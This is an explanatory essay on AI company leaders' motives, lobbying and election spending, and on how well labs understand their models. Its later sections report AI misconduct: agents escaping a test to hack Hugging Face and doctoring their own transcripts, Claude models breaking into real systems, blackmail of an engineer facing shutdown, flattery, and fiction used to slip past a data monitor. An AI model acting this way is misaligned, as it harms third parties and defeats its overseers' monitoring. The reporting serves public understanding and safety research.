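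In a September interview, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be an "ill-advised moment" while the company had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI had filed for an offering only three months before. Going public would have raised a lot of money, so the delay could be a sacrifice for safety. But OpenAI also lowered its revenue figure in September. Any company would rather not go public just after doing that, and either this or safety would have been reason enough to wait.

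Huang's financial interest is easier to see. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the labs, so he profits whichever lab wins the race, and a slowdown would reduce his sales. He may still be right that no new laws are needed, but he would have a strong reason to say so even if they were.

### Which laws the companies wanted

The charge that AI companies seek regulatory capture is easier to check than most claims about motives, because companies take public positions on bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are milder, and mainly require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. Pre-emption would let federal law override state laws like these.

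| Measure | What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | The governor vetoed it | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99–1 | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| SB 53 (2025) | The governor signed it | Supported it | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
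| RAISE Act (2025) | The governor signed it after changes | Supported it | Welcomed it and asked for a federal law |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But it would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

Anthropic's record on SB 53 and the RAISE Act does not look much like regulatory capture. The laws' main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they spare start-ups and fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. A company trying to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to choose such laws. Anthropic did benefit, because it already did most of what the laws require and its rivals now have to do it too.

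The suspicion is more reasonable about the compulsory outside tests that Amodei proposed in June 2026 for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new company training its first large model would have to pay for the tests before it had earned anything. Developers who let anyone download their models would find the tests even harder to deal with, since they cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But the government could also use its new power to block Anthropic's releases, and the company with the most capable models would usually face a new test first.

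Industries can also capture regulators by weakening rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. A federal law that overrode state laws and put little in their place would be an example. Andreessen, who warned about bootleggers, has spent millions on a campaign for a single, light set of national rules.

### Altman and the licence

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He wanted smaller companies left alone. On 8 May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

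A critic would say that he wanted licences when OpenAI was far ahead and licensing would have hindered its rivals, then dropped the idea when it might have hindered OpenAI. His defenders can point out that by 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had released a model close to the best American ones, and the White House had become hostile to regulation. Someone could also consistently want an agency to license a few giant projects and think that officials should not approve each release.

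The timing of OpenAI's lobbying helps to separate these explanations. In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, before Trump's election and DeepSeek's breakthrough, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill required no licence. So the changes of 2025 cannot explain why the company resisted rules milder than Altman's own proposal. OpenAI did have a consistent objection to SB 1047, which was that the federal government should set the rules instead of California. But when US senators asked Altman about government approval in 2025, he opposed that too.

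Altman has since moved back towards supporting strong oversight, this time at the international level. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI might "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", and argued for international oversight. The international body that he and Pachocki want, with the power to slow the most advanced work, would be at least as intrusive as the licensing agency he proposed earlier. He has tended to favour strict rules that were not close to passing and to resist weaker ones that were. He may want credit for supporting regulation without its burdens, or he may think AI is a matter for governments acting together. His response to a bill with a real chance of passing would help show which explanation is right.

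### Money in the 2026 elections

Much of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, are among its other biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its super PACs as backed by OpenAI, but the donors in the later filings are OpenAI's president and some of its investors. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act while its president was helping to pay for a campaign against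 Alex Bores, who helped write the law.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites campaign records showing that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition has limited force, because the donation can free up the nonprofit's other money for elections.

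The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which Anthropic backed, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and favours regulation.

The networks became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent most of its money for November on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but could win the goodwill of the next member of Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency groups using the same tactic and then boasting about how many of their candidates won. In South Carolina's close Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent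 $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on congressional races in the 2026 elections.

Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results support this, but a failed attempt to buy influence is not evidence of good motives. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and the network did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

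Both networks serve their donors' interests, though in different ways. If Leading the Future succeeds, its donors' companies will face fewer rules, while Public First's success would mean more rules for Anthropic, which funds it, and for Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic may still expect to benefit overall, but spending money to support laws that would restrict its own work is harder to explain as greed.

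### Whether AI should make the decisions

Six days after Anthropic's share sale, the news site Axios published a different accusation about power. Mills reported that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once doing so is safe. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show a machine drives better than people do, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Mills also quoted an old Anthropic slide, made public through litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

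She also gathered several of Amodei's past remarks. In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems directing human researchers, and an economy in which AI might decide how to distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than an AI would.

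His rivals had already begun to take the other side, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Musk was gloomier and repeated his view that superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors".

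Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency. He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused some rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story.

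Most of the remarks that Mills quotes are about tasks, so they do not show that Amodei wants AI to rule. His remark about distributing resources comes closest to showing this, but he offered it as one possibility, which people might derive from human values. His denial does not contradict Mills's report about his employees, because he was speaking for himself.

The line between tasks and government is also less clear than he makes it sound. Deciding which patient gets a liver, auditing a tax return and recommending parole are all tasks. A country that automated enough of them would have an AI government without having voted for one. This is as much a problem for Altman and Wang, whose companies sell AI agents that take over more and more work. In the statements quoted, neither man names a decision that his own company's systems will not make. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute, since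 the rivals stood to gain and Amodei stood to lose if Anthropic looked sinister in the week after its record share sale.

### What an interest proves

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Drug companies profit from saying that their vaccines work, and many of those vaccines do work. But a person's word is weaker evidence when they have an interest in being believed.

Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false. An independent expert would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so after hearing her you should think it 80% likely. An executive who profits from the claim might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so after hearing him you should think it about 53% likely (90 divided by 170). His statement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it is not evidence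 against it. If an executive admits something that hurts his company, his statement can be stronger evidence than the expert's. Suppose he would make the admission 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Starting again from even odds, you should think it about 86% likely.

By this reasoning, a leader's announcement that his next model will be astonishing deserves little weight on its own. Warnings of danger are harder to judge, because they may attract investors and talented recruits but also frighten the public and invite regulation. Mills found that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI because they feared it was feeding a political backlash. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of whether the warnings are advertising. If they attracted investors, we would expect the company to emphasise danger in the prospectus, but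 Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". This counts against the advertising theory, but it also raises the question of why the company gives investors a milder warning than Amodei gives readers of his essays.

Nobody has to rely on the leaders' word about the danger. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about it, and Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. Their estimates of the risk are close to Amodei's and Musk's. Hinton and Bengio could be wrong, but a wish to sell chatbots does not explain their estimates.

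The leaders deny that money comes first. Altman says that OpenAI will put its mission ahead of its returns if the two conflict, and that if the share price then falls, "it falls". OpenAI has no public shareholders yet, so nobody has tested this. In a post published alongside OpenAI's filing for a share offering, he also argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Amodei wrote in June that he warns about job losses to give governments and businesses time to adapt, not because he wants to be a "prophet of doom".

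Their best reply is that several of them gave the same warnings before there was much money in AI. Legg called AI the century's greatest risk three years before Google bought DeepMind. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wrote about extinction early in 2015, months before OpenAI existed. In 2016 Amodei, then a researcher at Google, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper on problems such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. These men did not invent the danger to sell a product they did not yet have. But even a person who has sincerely held a belief for years can decide, once he has $20 billion at stake, that it requires him to do what he would have wanted to do anyway.

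## How well the leaders and their companies understand their systems

A leader with excellent motives could still cause a disaster if he did not understand what his company was building. But people can understand a thing in some ways and not in others. A doctor may know that a drug cures nine patients in ten without knowing how it works, which patients it will fail to cure or how to help them. Similarly, engineers at an AI lab may predict a model's average performance accurately but be unable to explain its inner workings, foresee what it will do in a particular situation or correct it when it goes wrong.

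### Taking a model apart

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list many times before it produces an answer. In early image-recognition models, some activations stood for a single idea, as Amodei recounts in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. One went up when the picture contained a wheel, and another when it contained a car. In language models, most activations respond to many unrelated things, because a model has to represent more concepts than it has activations. Each concept is a pattern across many activations, and the patterns overlap.

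To separate them, researchers train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder. It builds up a dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training reduces the gap between x and the sum, and also reduces the total of the f's. Reducing the total makes nearly all the f's zero, so thousands of numbers become a short list of patterns, which researchers call features. If training reduced only the gap, the network could use a little of every pattern, and the result would be as unreadable as before. To name a feature, researchers read the passages of text in which it is strongest, or have another AI model read them.

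The name researchers give a feature is a guess, so they test it by changing the feature's strength and watching what the model does. When Anthropic's team strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. Claude answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. Amodei reports that the "Dallas" feature triggered a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to trigger "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

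It is also one of the method's clearest results. The same paper reported that the technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and that a person needed a few hours to understand how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words. Amodei wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model that might contain a billion or more, which would be about 3% at most.

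Companies can't rely on a model to explain how it works. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. In fact, one pathway inside the model had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a quicker method. Researchers train one copy of Claude to turn activations into an English description, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, so one that leaves out something important scores badly. When researchers applied the method to a model partway through a rhyming couplet, the description showed that the model had already planned to end the next line with "rabbit".

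However, the scoring rewards descriptions that the second copy can use and doesn't directly reward true ones, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Some descriptions include details that were never in the text the model was reading. Anthropic also tested the method on a model that its researchers had given a hidden motive. AI auditors found the motive in less than 3% of attempts without the method and 12–15% with it, so they still failed at least 85% of the time.

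### Admissions of ignorance

Leaders of AI companies rarely claim they can explain their models. Pichai told CBS in April 2023 that people in the field call them a "black box" and cannot always say why one gave a wrong answer. In May 2024 Altman told a United Nations conference in Geneva that OpenAI had "certainly" not solved interpretability.

Amodei has been the most forthcoming. In his April 2025 essay he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. He bet that researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. He feared this might be too late, because extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally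 ignorant of how such systems worked.

In September 2026 he wrote that researchers still understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, sees this as inconsistent with his belief that his company can safely build systems that are getting harder to steer. She also complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have, for competitive reasons, obscured details of how their models process information, which makes the models harder for others to monitor.

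These admissions are some evidence that Anthropic isn't ready, even though they also suggest its leader is honest. In November Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. It had been trying to understand models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Companies monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The team's work is urgent partly because Anthropic's newest models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has reported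 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

Anthropic can turn activations into text well enough to base some of its monitors on the method, although the team does not think such tools are reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. These are sensible decisions, since a tool can help detect problems even if nobody can fully explain how the model works. But they mean that two of the leading teams no longer expect a full explanation in time to help.

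Some researchers think the field has given up too soon. The news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes an argument by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. He re-examined a unit in an old image-recognition model that had seemed muddled because it responded to both cars and cats, and concluded that it was responding to a V shape found in both. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual units in language models were easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was unimpressed by Cammarata's post and wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. There is no agreed way to measure such a fraction, so Hilton's figure, like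 Amodei's, is an informed impression, though neither man thinks the fraction is large.

### Predicting the average

The companies are far better at predicting average performance, and Amodei helped to work out how. He was one of the researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published in 2020. A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's average error to its size, data and computing power. DeepMind published a well-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

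L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. To calculate it, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, change the sign and average the results. A lower loss is better. e to the power of −L is the typical probability the model gave the correct token.

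| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Across the first three rows, each step down takes about 100 times as much computation and brings a smaller improvement. The last row is the limit, because even a perfect model could not predict a writer's next word with certainty. Other researchers later fitted the same data and got somewhat different numbers but a curve of the same shape.

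Such curves give a company a real form of understanding, because they let it estimate what it will get before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

However, the loss is an average over everything from recipes to computer code, so a dangerous skill could appear without visibly changing it. Suppose a skill, whether writing sonnets or breaking into computers, affects one token in 10,000, and training raises the probability of getting that token right from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by about 4.6, so the average falls by about 0.0005, which is too little to notice in a loss of 2.13.

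Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some AI abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will complete 36%, and at 99% it will complete 82%. This improvement would look sudden to someone who counted only completed tasks. Someone who measured each step could have predicted it, but they would have had to know in advance which steps to measure.

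In his January essay, Amodei wrote that with more computing power and training tasks, AI gets predictably better at essentially "every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Even if he is right, this trend does not predict how a model will behave. A model with a lower loss is better at predicting both what an honest adviser would write and what a swindler would write. Later training determines which of them it resembles, and the formula does not cover that training.

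### Flattery, Hitler and insecure code

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update had done well in automated tests and trials with users, but OpenAI had no test for flattery before release.

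OpenAI could have foreseen that this model would flatter its users. Researchers had written about flattery in chatbots for years, and it was easy to guess that advisers would flatter the people who rate them. The company knew that chatbots could have this fault but did not check this model for it.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days earlier, Musk had announced that xAI had improved it significantly. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the instructions that its software gave the model before each answer. The new instructions told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered extremist posts in kind. The change had been live for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Days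 later, Musk said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. Both explanations may be partly right, but Musk's implies that the model itself also needed repair.

Other faults have been less obviously connected to the change that caused them. In early 2025 the researcher Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. In about a fifth of its answers to selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice or said things such as that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team asked other safety researchers how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the real ones highly surprising. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

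Interpretability research later gave at least a partial explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under several kinds of training. Using sparse autoencoders, they traced it to features associated with villainous characters, as if the model had inferred from the bad code what sort of character to play. They could reverse the effect by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. Researchers found a plausible cause and a fix within a few months, but the effect had taken them completely by surprise.

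Other faults are too slight for any single user to notice. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, Claude gives a lower probability that the AI investment bubble will burst if the user mentions possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentions Google or OpenAI. Presumably nobody at Anthropic asked for this. Such a bias is hard to find because researchers must ask the same question many times with one detail changed, and there are a great many details they could change.

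### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The AI agents escaped and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been warning signs weeks earlier. Amodei describes the agents as sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the program that graded them. This behaviour fits the general rule that training strengthens whatever scores well, but the rule did not lead anyone at OpenAI to expect this attack.

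OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and had no readings of the model's internal activity. They also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, and that they had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The best account of why the agents acted as they did therefore relies on records the agents had tried to alter.

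OpenAI's explanation is largely about security and supervision. The company says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running at the time. OpenAI also paused some training, and its technical report sets out changes to security, monitoring, training and alignment testing. Much of this did not require the company to explain its model's behaviour, but people who understood that behaviour better might have known that they needed stronger safeguards.

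Anthropic had its own incidents, including three that it disclosed on 30 July. An outside firm had misconfigured a test environment, giving Claude models internet access, and the models broke into real computer systems belonging to other people. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth case, in which it had deliberately given one of the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these events to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its new models, but knowing about them did not enable it to prevent the incidents.

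Axios notes that Meta has also reported a model hacking real systems during testing, so the problem extends beyond one careless company. It also occurs outside laboratories. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that someone was running with the open-source program OpenClaw. When a volunteer maintainer of a popular piece of software rejected code the agent had submitted, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

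### What the chief executives know

Of the seven leaders, only Amodei and Hassabis have worked as AI researchers. Amodei took a doctorate in biophysics, joined the field in 2014 and later led research at OpenAI. Hassabis designed video games before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Altman left Stanford after two years of computer science to found a start-up, and then ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Zuckerberg wrote the first version of Facebook as a student at Harvard. Musk has degrees in physics and economics. Huang and Nadella trained as electrical engineers, and Huang designed chips before he founded Nvidia.

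A research background helps a leader ask good questions and recognise evasive answers, but it does not let him see what his staff see. On the day OpenAI updated GPT-4o, Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Some of OpenAI's expert testers had already reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its measurements looked good. Two days later, Altman called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". It is not publicly known whether he had heard about the testers' doubts. Some people in his company knew more than he told the public, and better reporting within OpenAI might have been enough to prevent the problem.

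For a week after the Hugging Face breach, nobody at OpenAI knew about it, so better reporting to Altman would not have helped. The company's logs recorded much of what the agents did, but nobody was reading them. A chief executive with a doctorate often knows no more than one without about why a model took a particular action, because the science that would explain it does not exist yet. Anthropic's models broke into other people's systems even though the company had a chief executive with a doctorate, Amodei, and one of the field's best interpretability teams.

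### Putting a fault right

OpenAI quickly corrected its model's flattery by going back to an earlier version. Repairing a model without discarding it is harder, and Anthropic has published the most detailed account of an attempt.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in tests built around fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. The AI behaved equally well in both sets of examples, so the reasoning seems to explain the larger drop.

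The researchers then tried training data that looked quite different from the tests. In these conversations, the user rather than Claude faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave advice. This data produced the same improvement as their largest set of dilemmas resembling the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas resembling the tests could bring the test score close to zero without making the model much better elsewhere, so a company that trains on its own test can stop detecting a fault without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of that training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

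Kutasov and colleagues also have an explanation for the original problem. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model had to act in an unfamiliar situation, it seemed to fall back on the text it first learned from, including science fiction about treacherous machines. In support of this, they found more misbehaviour when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, they reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work better than others.

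Fiction can also teach a model to misbehave. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave, while getting past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses to screen its data. Claude was allowed to practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, since a real saboteur might not have the monitor to practise on, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But the monitor was supposed to judge what a text would teach a model, and it passed stories that taught bad behaviour.

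Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Shone and Dunlap looked inside models treated this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Someone who only questioned such a model might well have thought the knowledge was gone.

The outlook is better for faults that developers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten of these faults, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and kept the ones that scored well. The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the agents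 had not trained on. However, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that the tests are only stand-ins for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most of today's models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Evans also thinks well of today's models, and finds current methods impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. Lindsey is more critical of the methods, and writes that alignment training often carries over poorly from one kind of situation to another.

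### Aspirin and AI

People use many things they cannot fully explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it relieves pain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still disagree about how they work. A defender of the AI companies could say that Amodei exaggerated when he called our ignorance of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and that nobody should distrust him for selling a useful product before anyone fully understands how it works.

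He probably did exaggerate a little, since brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive. But when doctors don't have a theory of how a drug works, they can rely on trials. Before a new drug goes on sale, its maker normally has to give it to randomly chosen patients in a trial and compare their results with those of the other patients. The patients in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug later, every pill contains the same molecule, and doctors keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale. An outside regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough.

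AI developers can run experiments that drug companies cannot. They can put the same model through the same situation 10,000 times, then change one word and run it all again. They can read every number inside the model while it works, and go back to an earlier version if a new one is worse. When Kutasov's team removed a single step from their training recipe, misbehaviour rose to 19%. A doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness with one part of the treatment removed. For ordinary failures that happen often and get noticed, such as wrong answers or broken code, this kind of testing may make up for a lack of theory as well as anything in medicine does.

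But a model, unlike a pill, can react to being in a trial. Anthropic used its text-description method on Claude during a test of whether it would do destructive things while writing code. In 16% of cases, the descriptions suggested that Claude had registered the situation as a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in conversations with real users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence than good results in a drug trial, although this does not prove that Claude would have behaved worse in real life.

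AI labs also replace their models every few months, whereas aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1899. Developers therefore have to judge how far last year's test results apply to this year's more capable system. A similar judgement went wrong in medicine in 2006, when doctors in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, a drug that had seemed safe in monkeys at 500 times the dose. All six were critically ill within a day, because the monkeys' immune cells differed from human ones in an important way that nobody had understood in time.

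Even extensive testing can miss rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each task, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, one can be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a model doing 100 million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason, but a side effect normally harms only the person who took the drug.

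The TGN1412 trial went terribly wrong, but it harmed only the six volunteers, who had agreed to take part and were already in a hospital. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during the test. When an experiment can escape, running more experiments can cause harm as well as make the product safer, so developers need some reason to expect that the next one will stay contained.

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that their audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They were somewhat reassured because they believed models were not yet capable enough for faults like blackmail to be catastrophic. By September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet.

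## How the leaders' predictions have turned out

Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet by some time between March and September 2027. How seriously to take this depends partly on how accurate his earlier predictions have been. The leaders' past predictions also help to show whether they deserve to be called visionaries.

### How to score a prediction

A prediction needs a date and a checkable outcome before anyone can score it. Ideally it also has a probability, because a claim that something "could" happen isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen.

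In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple score for forecasts that come with probabilities:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, or 2.5 over ten predictions. The table gives the totals for someone who says 90% ten times.

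| Times right out of ten | Calculation | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 | 3.3 |
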